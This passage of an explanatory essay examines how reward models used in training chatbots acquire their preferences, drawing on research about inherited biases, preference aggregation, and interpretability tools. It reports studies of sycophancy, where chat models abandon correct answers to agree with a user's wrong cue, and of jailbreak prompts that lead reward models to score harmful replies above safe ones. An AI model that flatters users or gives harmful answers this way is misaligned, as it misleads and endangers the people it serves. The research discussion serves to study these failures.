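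If reward models work the same way, the total number of pairs matters less than the number that contrast the values in question. A few thousand pairs that contrast independence with family might then have more effect than 100,000 general ones.

Even directly relevant comparisons may not shift a model's preferences if they are evenly balanced. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven copies of a Llama model different political leanings, from almost always matching the Republican majority's answer on survey questions to almost always matching the Democratic one. They then trained each copy further on an equal mix of the two parties' answers. Ordinary fine-tuning brought every copy close to an even split. DPO, which trains on comparisons between answers, left the copies close to where they had started. It needed a clear majority of opposing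 answers to move the extreme copies to an even split.

The implicit-reward formula explains why. If half the pairs favour answer A and half favour answer B, the best fit gives the two the same score. In DPO, the score measures change from the starting model, so equal scores mean that both answers' probabilities have changed by the same factor, and a model that started out favouring A four to one still does. An ordinary reward model's scores aren't measured relative to a starting model, so balanced pairs push the scores themselves together, whichever answer the base model favoured. The DPO result therefore shouldn't carry over, and balanced comparisons that set agency against communion ought to shrink the inherited gap, at least for the questions they cover. Christian and colleagues didn't train on such comparisons.

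### Inherited machinery

A base model can also pass on a mechanism. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) look for one mechanism behind several biases that researchers usually treat as separate. They studied chat models, not reward models. The models answered multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a cue that pointed to a wrong option. The cue could be a user's remark such as "I think the answer is B", a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or a worked example with the wrong label.

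The attention part of each layer has several units called *heads*. In three models, Gupta and colleagues found the eight heads that mattered most and used activation patching to reset their outputs to their values without the cue. This reversed 69 to 92 percent of the answers the cues had changed, across all four kinds of cue. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8 percent.

Sycophancy seems to come at least partly from pretraining, although it is commonly attributed to training on human preferences. To test whether tuning had built the bias into these heads, the researchers copied some of the heads' weights from pretrained models into tuned versions of the same models, which should have removed any bias that tuning had created. A version of Tulu 3 trained on example conversations but not yet on preferences gave in to cues 80 percent of the time before the copy and 81 to 82 percent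 afterwards. Most of the pretrained models also gave in to cues when the questions were presented as plain text.

Pretrained models rarely answer correctly in a chat format, so they have few correct answers to abandon. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, made it give in to cues as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Gupta and colleagues conclude that learning to act as an assistant can activate a mechanism the pretrained model already has.

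The base model supplies the heads, but later training affects how strongly the model uses them. The effect of cues grew during the final reinforcement learning stage in 12 of 13 comparisons, 11 of them statistically significant. The rewards at that stage came from programs that check answers, so a reward model's approval of agreement can't explain the increase. Meta's chatbot was also clearly less susceptible to cues than Tulu 3, which started from the same pretrained model.

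The finding may not extend far beyond multiple-choice questions. When the models answered in free text, patching the heads reversed only about 16 percent of the changed answers in a Gemma model and 7 percent in a Llama model, barely more than patching random heads did.

This adds a second possible origin for sycophancy in reward models. The first is the preference data, where Sharma and colleagues found by regression that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of people's choices. A reward model that starts from one of these chat models presumably starts with the same heads. But the heads may have little effect on its scores, because scoring a finished answer is a different task from choosing one. Patching them in a reward model, on pairs where the user suggests a wrong answer, would show whether they contribute to its approval of agreement.

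### Where the base model's leaning comes from

If a reward model's approval traces back to its base model, the base model's own leaning probably comes from the text it learned from. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found a strong correlation between the political stances in openly available training data and those of the models trained on it. The correlation was already present in most base models. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, followed language models through reinforcement learning and found that the choice of base model and pretraining data had persistent effects, compared with the choice of feedback data or training method.

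A leaning can also come from another model. Liu and colleagues used their politically slanted Llama models as teachers for smaller models from three families. The students picked up the teachers' preferences even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, so a small model's leaning may come from a model its users have never seen.

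None of this explains why Llama leans towards agency and Gemma towards communion. The training experiments show that swapping the base model changes the reward model, but Llama and Gemma differ in pretraining text, vocabulary, architecture and size. Isolating the effect of the text would require pretraining two models that differ only in that text, which is expensive even at a small scale.

The origin of a preference also doesn't tell us which feature the reward model responds to. "Freedom" may score well in a Llama-based model because of what it means, or because Llama assigns the word a high probability after a question about the greatest thing ever and the reward head partly rewards probable answers. A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing words that are equally probable under the base model. If agency words still scored higher in the Llama-based model, something about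 their meaning would be driving the scores. If the difference disappeared, the apparent preference for freedom would be explained by how predictable the word is.

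## How does a reward model's approval differ from human moral sentiment?

Even if a reward model scores "freedom" highly because of what the word means, its approval isn't obviously the same kind of thing as a person's admiration for someone who fought for freedom. Hume and Smith were explaining a feeling about people's conduct and character, whereas a reward model computes a number for a piece of text. Some differences between the two follow directly from how developers build reward models. Others depend on which theory of moral sentiment is right:

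| | Reward model | Person | How firm is the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The text of a response | Someone's character or act | Firm, although a text can describe an act |
| Form | A score that has meaning only next to another response's score | Praise, blame or indifference | Firm for the score, but praise may also be partly comparative |
| Source | A base model, then fitting to labels | Feeling and upbringing | Firm for the training procedure, but theories disagree about how much of human approval is innate |
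| Correction | Retraining | Reflection and argument | Firm for the network, but it's unclear how often argument changes people's feelings |

### Judging a text

Suppose a user asks for a eulogy for a cruel man, and a reward model scores one draft above another. The higher score may reflect better writing, but it doesn't show that the model approves of the man. A person reading the same draft could admire the writing, detest the man, and think less of the writer for praising him.

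A reward model's scores for one-word answers are easy to misread as moral judgments. In a 2025 study, Christian and colleagues searched for short answers that a Gemma-based reward model would score highly when asked for the worst thing ever. The search found "regret" and "despair", which scored well because they suit the question. A similar search for low-scoring answers turned up "Jews", mixed with fragments of code, for both the greatest thing ever and the worst. If the low score meant that the model ranked Jews among bad things, the word should have scored well as an answer to the question about the worst thing. The result is still worrying, because a chatbot trained on such scores could learn to avoid mentioning a group at all.

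The labels have the same limitation. A rater who picks one response over another may be expressing moral approval or may just find that response clearer. Even a reward model that predicted every choice perfectly would be predicting choices that only sometimes involve moral sentiment.

People can also disapprove of both options, which a reward model can't do because its scores have no natural zero.

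Whether a reward model's lack of feeling matters depends on the theory of moral judgement. If approval is a kind of pleasure, as Hume thought, a score produced without pleasure isn't moral approval, however well it matches what people say. On the dyadic theory, a network that reliably detected an agent harming a victim would have more in common with human judgement than it would on Hume's.

### Learning and changing one's mind

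People's approvals also come partly from training by others. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes psychological mechanisms by which people learn social rules, follow them, and punish those who break them. A reward model does something like learning the rules when developers fit it to labels, but it has no conduct of its own to govern by them. Its low scores work somewhat like punishment for the chatbot in training, but only because developers use them that way. Whether people's motivation to follow norms comes from something simpler is an open question in psychology, so we can't assume that human approval has no simpler drivers.

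Human moral sentiment and a reward model's approval also change in different ways. A person may permanently give up a prejudice after hearing a good argument against it. If a user puts the same argument in a prompt, it may affect the score of the response to that prompt, but it doesn't change the network's weights, so the model scores the next user's response as it would have anyway. Developers have to retrain or edit the network to make a lasting change. A generative reward model can write out reasons before it judges, which is a little closer to reflection, but those reasons don't change its weights either.

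We shouldn't exaggerate how well people do here, as Hume's remarks on stubborn sentiments and the dumbfounding interviews suggest.

### Whose approval is it?

A moral sentiment belongs to one person, whereas a reward model's score combines the choices of many raters in a way that can produce a ranking most of them would reject.

Suppose 55 percent of raters rank response A above B and B above C, while the other 45 percent rank B above C and C above A. They compare every pair, and always choose according to their ranking:

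| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, which makes A what voting theorists call a *Condorcet winner* (*Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, 2025). But a reward model fitted to these choices gives B the highest score.

The reason lies in the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss stops falling when each response's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual ones. For A, this means

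σ(r(A) − r(B)) + σ(r(A) − r(C)) = 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10

where σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If we set A's score to 0, the scores that satisfy all three conditions are about 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. The model therefore predicts that 63 percent of people prefer B to A, although only 45 percent do. It makes up for this by underestimating how often B beats C, at 82 percent instead of 100. Both B's actual wins and its predicted wins add up to 1.45. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so ranking responses by score is the same as ranking them by total wins.

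Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons ranks any number of responses by their total wins, a voting rule called the *Borda count*. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give any response any score. Real training only approximates these conditions.

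*Hidden context* is their name for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. Here it's which of the two groups a rater belongs to, but it could also be the rater's income, mood or reading of the instructions.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that, according to Xiao and colleagues (2025), RLHF does respect majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. That assumption doesn't fit the example, in which everyone votes on every pair. Many real datasets probably fall in between, because even if only one person labels each pair, the network also learns from similar pairs that other people labelled.

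### Is the majority's choice better?

B's win may be reasonable, depending on how strongly the raters feel. Suppose the larger group would give A 10 points and B 9, and the smaller group would give B 10 and A 0. B then averages 9.45 and A only 5.5. But the larger group might instead give A 10 and B 1, while the smaller group gives B 10 and A 8. Then A averages 9.1 and B about 5. The raters' rankings, and so their comparisons, are the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone.

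They illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. The information matters a great deal to the few who need the grant. If people rated how useful it was, the average could favour including it. When people compare answers instead, each person's choice counts equally, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that mention the grant.

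The third response, C, affects the result even though nobody ranks it first. Without C, A would score higher than B, because 55 percent of raters prefer A to B. B leads only because everyone prefers it to C, so its approval depends partly on which weak alternatives the developers happened to include. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists similar problems with the Borda count, including that adding near-copies of an option can change the winner and that the rule can favour a widely acceptable second choice over an option that a majority strongly prefers.

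Raters can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the larger group pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.90 and C's would rise to 1.00, so A would win with its original 1.10. The reward model learns the false preferences, whereas lying about a moral sentiment doesn't usually change it.

Comparisons can even hide that the raters form two groups. Suppose half the raters rank A above B above C and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone had guessed, and all three responses get the same score. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices can't, in general, reveal such groups, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

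So the score may not represent the approval of any person or group. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) denies that pooling people's comparisons recovers a neutral "human preference". The result depends on who the raters were, which pairs they saw and what loss the developers used. Later training can also enlarge the effect of a small gap between scores, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns. In the example, B scores 0.53 higher than A. If a chatbot starts out equally likely to give either response, maximising the score with a penalty of weight β = 0.1 for drifting from the starting model makes it about 200 times as likely to give B as A.

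### Two instructions, one score

Raters can also disagree because developers gave them different instructions. In about half of the HH-RLHF comparisons, raters chose the more helpful and honest reply, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half separately and on both together. They then tested them on *jailbreaks*, prompts that someone has designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

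| Training comparisons | Scores the harmful reply above the safe one | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Harmful replies to jailbreaks usually do what the user asked, so they look helpful. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that training one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness is one cause of jailbreaks. But this training led to roughly half as many failures as training on helpfulness alone, so it is a cause only in comparison with a better way of combining the two goals.

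Researchers have tried a *distributional* reward model, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. A middling score could mean that everyone finds a reply mediocre, or that some raters love it and others hate it, and the range distinguishes these cases. In one version, the text of the responses accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores when the model learned from helpfulness comparisons and 77 percent when it learned from harmlessness comparisons. When it learned from both, the figure was 53 percent, a correct sign that something outside the text was affecting the labels.

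The range can also be used to make the model favour safer responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the bottom of its range, which penalises responses that are very good by one standard and very bad by the other. In the best case, this cut jailbreak failures to 13.4 percent, while agreement about helpfulness was 66.2 percent. People who feel torn about a response may also choose the safer option, but the distributional model does so only because the researchers chose to score responses this way.

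### Whose opinions score highest?

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the scores of seven open reward models with the opinions of real survey respondents. Each model scored every possible answer to questions from American opinion polls. Yang turned the scores into percentages:

share of an answer = e^(its score) / (sum of e^score over all the answers)

The shares show how a population with the reward model's "opinions" would have voted. Yang then measured how closely these shares matched the answers of 60 demographic groups.

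The closeness of the match depended mainly on the reward model. In a second dataset, PRISM, the best model scored 0.930 out of 1 for its match with all respondents together, and the worst scored 0.732. But the groups that matched best were largely the same across models. On the American polls, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67. The closest match was with people from the American South who had less formal education.

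Part of this surprising result may come from the formula. If a reward model gives four answers scores of 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1, the formula gives each answer a share between 22 and 28 percent. A nearly even split is never very far from the views of a divided public, and it best matches the groups whose members disagree most with one another. A reward model that barely distinguishes the answers could therefore get a good result without reflecting anyone's opinions. Comparing only each model's highest-scoring answer would avoid this problem.

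Yang also tested for stereotypes. One question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The description doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". Across many such questions, two of the seven reward models tended to choose the stereotyped answer and two tended to choose "unknown", so the models didn't share a single set of prejudices.

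Yang also described a person in the prompt, or told the model to answer as a member of some group, to see whether its scores would move towards that group's opinions. The scores hardly moved, and most models matched the groups better without these additions. Unlike someone taking up Hume's general point of view, these reward models couldn't reliably adopt another viewpoint even when the prompt supplied it. Most of the data is from 2024, so newer models may do better.

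Researchers, including Abdulhai and colleagues in 2023, have also measured the moral foundations of language models. These results are only indirect evidence about reward models, even when developers used one to train the language model. A chatbot's answers may give more weight to fairness than authority because of its base model, the example conversations it was trained on or the reward. Yang also notes that language models often refuse opinion questions or change their answers when the format changes. The word-list comparison of Llama- and Gemma-based reward models is more direct evidence, but it covers only one-word answers.

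### Comparing scores with human rankings

Christian and colleagues directly compared reward models' scores with people's rankings, though not on moral questions. The human rankings came from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two subjects from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million comparisons of some 7,500 subjects. Ten reward models scored the same subjects as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept ever.

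The correlation between the human ranking and a reward model's ranking averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. Ignoring ties, this average means that people and the reward model put about 65 percent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. Two reward models agreed more with each other than with people, putting about 78 percent of pairs in the same order.

People ranked "the universe" first, but the reward models ranked it 320th on average. Five of the ten models put "unconditional love" first. The most troubling gap was for "Black people", which people ranked about 203rd and the reward models ranked 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the models learn to mark down the names of groups because those names often appear in the unsafe responses that raters reject.

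The site's users aren't a representative sample. They also saw pictures and answered a different question from the one in the reward models' prompt. Naming any ethnic group as the greatest thing ever would be an odd reply, and the oddness alone might lower the reply's score, without any learned prejudice. A fairer test would be to swap one group's name for another in an otherwise identical, ordinary reply.

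### The pleasure of being approved of

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a theory of why people care about each other's feelings and opinions. He thinks the brain has innate rewards, much like those in reinforcement learning, and that a circuit deep in the brain produces several social ones. *Sympathy reward* makes it pleasant when a friend or someone we admire seems happy, and unpleasant when they seem to suffer. *Approval reward* makes it pleasant when such a person seems to feel good about us or what we are doing. Sympathy reward can reverse with enemies, so that their suffering becomes pleasant.

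Just imagining the other person's reaction can trigger either reward. A teenager whose friends admire honesty can feel proud of telling the truth when they aren't there, because she imagines what they would think. Byrnes uses this to explain why people follow norms when nobody is watching. Sympathy reward doesn't always lead people to help, because someone pained by a friend's suffering can also stop the pain by looking away.

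Approval reward is the pleasure of *being approved of*. This differs from approving of others, since someone can love praise but rarely give it. Hume and Smith were mostly trying to explain approval of others. Byrnes connects the two by suggesting that people criticise liars partly because doing so earns the approval of friends who value honesty.

In RLHF, the reward model only gives approval. The chatbot's responses receive it, so if either model resembles a person seeking praise, it's the chatbot. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, but this doesn't show that the chatbot enjoys approval or imagines anyone giving it.

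One reader of Byrnes's essays asked how approval reward could explain the *start* of norm enforcement, since punishing liars wins approval only if people already see it as a sign of valuing honesty. Byrnes replied that people first get angry for ordinary reasons, such as missing out on pizza because their sister wants sushi. Once others learn that anger at something means that someone opposes it, he said, showing anger can win approval. The reader found this plausible but wanted more detail about how someone comes to count as an enemy.

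Another reader pointed out that people feel guilty about things they are sure nobody will discover. Byrnes answered that a belief doesn't stop a gut reaction, just as people can be nervous about sitting on a sealed box with a spider inside even when they know it can't escape. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since it can explain guilt whether or not the person expects to be found out. A third reader complained that if approval reward can explain why someone saves up for a car, it can explain almost anything.

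Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has yet identified the brain cells his theory describes, and he doubts that psychological experiments could settle the matter. In June 2026 he also added a note to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, his earlier essay on a related subject, saying that very little of it was still worth reading. His theory helps separate kinds of approval that are easy to confuse, but it's too speculative to use as evidence of what reward models lack.

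### What people and reward models share

Comparing reward models with moral sentiment at its best can make people look better than they are. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that raters may reward a confident answer even when it's wrong. Studies by Sharma, Bharadwaj and their colleagues found that people also often choose replies that agree with the user or flatter them. Length can sway people too, since a long answer looks thorough to someone who doesn't check it. Hutcheson recognised that moral approval also responds to appearances.

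Some of these shared weaknesses are unsurprising because reward models learn from people's choices, and may learn mostly from quick ones. A rater who spends a minute on two long replies gives a first impression, which is closer to a raw feeling than to the corrected judgement that Hume described. If the same raters discussed each pair and then chose again, a reward model trained on their first choices might agree less often with their second.

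Similar responses don't prove a similar cause. Christian and colleagues compare one of their results with framing effects in people. People choosing between two holidays tend to prefer the one with more good features, but when asked which to cancel, they tend to pick the one with more striking bad features, which can be the same holiday. The reward models' scores distinguished more finely among positive words in response to a question about the best thing ever, and on average more finely among negative words in response to one about the worst, although only half the models showed the second pattern. The holiday choices show a bias because people contradict themselves, whereas a reward model that distinguishes more finely among bad things when someone asks for the worst one may simply be answering the question.

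Christian and colleagues also compared the higher scores of common words to the *mere-exposure effect*, people's tendency to like things more after seeing them often. All ten models gave common words higher scores as answers for the best thing ever, and seven did so for the worst thing ever. Positive words are more common in English, so they repeated the analysis with each word's emotional tone held constant. The effect then remained in two models for the best thing and appeared in eight for the worst. In a reward model, the effect may instead be left over from the base model.

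## When no simpler driver is found, is the approval primitive?

In the example of the reward model that scores gentle corrections above curt ones, matched pairs, regressions and rewrites have turned up no simpler driver. The approval may be primitive, or the search may have failed for another reason. Further tests can distinguish many of these possibilities.

### Five readings of an unexplained approval

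The approval may come from noise in the labels. If raters chose between gentle and curt corrections almost at random, the gentle ones could have won slightly more often by luck, and the reward model could have learned to prefer them. To check, the researcher can collect fresh labels and train a new reward model on them. If the approval came from luck, it probably won't reappear.

Retraining on the old labels can reveal whether an approval came from chance in the training process, but not whether it came from an accident in the labels, because every copy could learn that accident. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and measured how much the score gap between accepted and rejected responses varied from model to model. The average variance was 2.37 for chat and 0.09 for reasoning, or standard deviations of about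 1.5 and 0.3 points. An unexplained gap of one point between two chat replies might therefore disappear in the next training run. Varying the base model also helps. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data diverged on unfamiliar data, and agreed less when they came from different pretraining runs. An approval that recurs only in models with the same base is probably inherited from that base.

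The researcher's list may lack the right feature. For example, many gentle corrections begin by crediting what the user got right, and the reward model may be responding to that. If so, the gap should be large for gentle corrections that give credit and small for those that don't, and a careful reader could learn this pattern and apply it to new pairs. If deleting the credit then closes the gap, the researcher has found the driver.

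A driver can also be missed because its effect depends on the prompt, as it may with refusals. Softening phrases might raise the score when the user is upset and lower it when the user has asked for blunt criticism. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) notes that reward functions built from sparse-autoencoder features typically give each feature the same weight for every input, which would miss this kind of effect. Finding opposite effects for the two kinds of prompt would be evidence of such a driver, provided they also appear on new prompts, because a researcher who tries enough ways of dividing the prompts will find some apparent effects by chance.

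The cause may instead be spread over many parts of the network. Resetting any one part would then barely change the score. Resetting a particular fifty together would close the gap, but resetting fifty random parts would not. This could also explain why removing a single direction does not eliminate some biases. But even a cause spread across the network may be simple to describe in terms of the reply. For example, thousands of units could together detect whether a reply credits the user.

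Finally, the reward model may approve of gentleness itself, rather than something simpler. Ruling out the alternatives is some evidence for this, and the scores can provide more. A writer can make a correction gentle with a joke, a question, some praise or an admission of having made the same mistake. If each technique raises the score roughly in proportion to how much gentler it makes the correction, and none raises it when the correction stays harsh, then "gentle" predicts the scores better than any list of the techniques, and the approval of gentleness is primitive at that level of description.

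### The same network, different features

If a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on the reward model and finds features that account for the approval, another training run might have produced different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on identical data in the same order and changed only the random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if it closely matched one in the other autoencoder, both in what activates it and in what it adds to the reconstructed state. Two autoencoders trained on a small language model, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42 percent of them. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30 percent.

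Many of the unshared features were still easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. So a good description is weak evidence that another run would find the same feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the small language model GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, though their matching rule was looser because it ignored what activates a feature. Most features reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. Removing these unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones, and many of them responded only to word fragments or punctuation. The unstable features also tended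 to lie in a region of the model's internal state that was much the same from run to run, although each run divided it differently.

How a run divides the region can decide whether an approval looks primitive. Suppose a region has only two dimensions, a gentle correction has the values 3 and 4 there, and the reward head's weights are 0.6 and 0.8. Two autoencoders could describe this as follows:

| Autoencoder | Feature | Activity | Weight | Contribution to the score |
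|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Warmth | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| First | Tact | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Second | Gentle correction | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The second autoencoder has one feature, pointing in the same direction as the reward head, in place of the first autoencoder's separate features for warmth and tact. The total is 5 points with either autoencoder. But the approval appears to reduce to warmth and tact with the first, and appears primitive with the second, where it has its own feature, even though the network hasn't changed.

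More training data makes features more repeatable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design, the share of closely matching features rose from 2 percent with 5 million tokens to 29 percent with 50 million. Yet even the autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the internal states nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the same features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring independent runs with unlimited data to give approximately the same features and activities, apart from order and sign.

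### Good scores for the wrong features

Repeatable features could still be the wrong ones. To test this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial internal states from 3,200 features they had chosen. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four autoencoder designs each captured about 71 percent of the variation in the states. But three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. The designs recovered mainly the most common features. Gentle corrections are probably rare in the text on which researchers train autoencoders, so autoencoders could easily miss a driver of the reward model's scores for these corrections.

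Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on real language models, holding parts of them at random values or letting those parts move only a limited distance from a random start. These versions scored 0.87 on a test of how well a language model's descriptions of features predict when those features are active, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits. The ordinary features may still be meaningful, because the versions with limited movement could also learn. Their directions could reach a similarity of 0.6 (where 1 means identical) to a useful direction unrelated to their random start. But good scores on these tests don't show that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

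*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection of sparse autoencoder benchmarks. The two that failed turn off features linked to one concept and check that other concepts survive, which is close to what a causal reduction needs. One gave autoencoders lower scores the longer they trained, at least when it turned off 50 or more features. The other ranked an artificial autoencoder with exactly the right features below 11 of 35 trained ones. The test of feature descriptions gave consistent scores, but Chanin couldn't check it against known features, because the artificial features have no meaning that words could describe.

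Explanations that point to parts of the network have a similar problem. A *circuit* is a set of parts and connections that supposedly carries out a task. Researchers usually test one by replacing the signals outside it, often with signals from another prompt, and checking how closely the output matches the original. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to pairs of equal-sized circuits that automatic methods had found in language models. In 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that scored higher was worse at reproducing the model's behaviour on new prompts. In partly artificial models with known mechanisms, the range was 2.5 to 16.2 percent.

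The replaced signals seem partly responsible, because they give the circuit inputs it wouldn't normally receive. Geng and colleagues selected 100 of these mistakes and restored some of the original signals, which corrected the ranking in 96. But the mistakes were usually small. When the replacements came from other prompts, the wrongly preferred circuits in the ordinary language models were only about 1 to 2 percentage points worse on average. The measure of behaviour also used replaced signals, so it isn't a perfect standard either. The result is a reason for caution about patching in reward models, where nobody has run the same comparison.

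### A feature that seemed to track good reasoning

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) show how an incorrect name can seem correct. They collected 1,000 solutions that had received high rewards during reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and 1,000 that had received low rewards. The rewards didn't come from a reward model trained on human preferences, but the same mistake could happen with one.

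They trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's internal states for these solutions, then kept the features that best distinguished the two groups. On a scale where 1 means complete separation and 0 means heavy overlap, the selected features scored 0.79, while all 16,384 features together scored 0.005. This separation doesn't establish that the selected features represent good reasoning.

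A final answer appeared in a box in 99 percent of the high-reward solutions, compared with 69 percent of the low-reward ones. Checking only for the box would sort 65 percent of the solutions correctly. Length, the box and a properly closed reasoning section together gave an AUC of 0.70, and a simple classifier based on words and short phrases reached 0.75 on solutions it hadn't seen. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't separate the groups at all. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their features mostly track whether a solution is complete.

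Their evidence against the "good reasoning" label is stronger than their evidence for the new one. The 0.70 has a margin of plus or minus 0.20. Removing the formatting cues also barely affected the word-based classifier, so the groups must differ in other ways, perhaps in the kinds of problem they contain. A direct test would remove the final answer from good solutions and add one to unfinished bad ones. If the features depended on whether a final answer was present, they would be tracking completeness.

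The approval of gentle corrections could involve the same confusion. A gentle reply often explains the right answer, while a curt one stops after "no", so a feature named "gentleness" might respond to the explanation.

### The case for seeking drivers

A reward model gives sensible scores to many replies written after its training. It can't have a separate approval for each, so it must apply something it learned from old cases to new ones. This resembles Hume's argument that our duties are too numerous for each to have its own instinct. If a few principles produce the scores, a researcher who finds them can predict scores for untested cases.

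However, the shared principles may not be simple. A network could score a new reply by its resemblance to thousands of earlier ones, much as an experienced editor recognises a clumsy sentence without applying a rule. Successful generalisation shows that the network has learned regularities, but not that there are only a few of them.

Identifying a driver also gives developers something to check and change, which they lack when an approval has no known driver. Fein and colleagues, for example, reduced the penalty for hedging by removing one direction. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a way to find features linked to formatting and suppress them while a reward model scores responses, without retraining the model.

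But changing an interpretable feature isn't always useful. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders and used their features to steer language models. The rank correlation between how interpretable an autoencoder was and how well it steered was about 0.30, so the more interpretable of two autoencoders also steered better about 65 percent of the time. The correlation disappeared when they selected the features that most affected the model's confidence in its next word. Developers can also change an approval without explaining it, by retraining on comparisons that contradict it.

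### The case for stopping

Someone who accepts a reward model's approval of gentle corrections as primitive can argue that a list of features leaves out how the features fit together. "I can see why you'd think that" is kind before a patient explanation but sarcastic before an insult. Counting such phrases misses this difference, however many are on the list.

A driver can include context and still be simple. For example, "acknowledges the user's reasoning before correcting it" is short, and a person can recognise it without seeing the score. But a description that needs a new exception for every few prompts is no longer simpler than the approval.

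A stronger reason for stopping is that an auditor who must find an explanation will probably accept a bad one, and may then stop testing. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study by Heap and colleagues (2025) in which sparse autoencoders produced plausible descriptions even for language models with random weights. But calling an approval "primitive" can also end testing too early, because it makes the result of a search that was too narrow sound like a discovery. Controls such as random networks and simple word counts guard against bad explanations better than giving up on explanation does.

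An auditor can also test what a reward model does without knowing why. To check whether it rewards gentleness at the expense of safety, the auditor can write gentle but unsafe replies and score them. This is often the quickest way to answer a specific question, but auditors only test the cases they think of, and knowing the driver can suggest others. For example, if the driver is credit for what the user got right, the auditor could test conversations where the user got nothing right and a chatbot might invent something to praise.

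### Can "primitive" be more than relative?

In "On Brute Facts" (1958), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that a fact is brute only relative to the description one is trying to explain. A customer owes a grocer money because he supplied her with potatoes, so the fact that he supplied them is brute relative to the debt. But he supplied them by, for example, having them taken to her house and left there, and that fact is brute relative to the supplying.

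The lowest-level explanation need not be the best one. In "Philosophy and Our Mental Life" (1975), Hilary Putnam asked why a square peg fits through a square hole but not through a round hole of the same width. One could in principle work out the answer from the position of every particle, but Putnam preferred to say that the peg and the board are rigid and the peg is too wide at the corners, which also covers pegs made of other materials. If jokes, questions and praise all raise the score when they make a correction gentle, explaining the higher score by gentleness has the same advantage over listing the network's weights.

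So we can reasonably stop at gentleness even though the network computes it from something else. This makes the approval primitive at a useful level, but not absolutely. We can't remove that qualification by calling an approval primitive when no shorter description predicts the same scores, because length depends on the language. One language may have a single word for "gentle correction", while another needs a phrase about warmth and tact. Translating between them adds at most a fixed length, but when the descriptions are only a few words long, that can be enough to change which is shorter. The two autoencoders in the example differ in this way.

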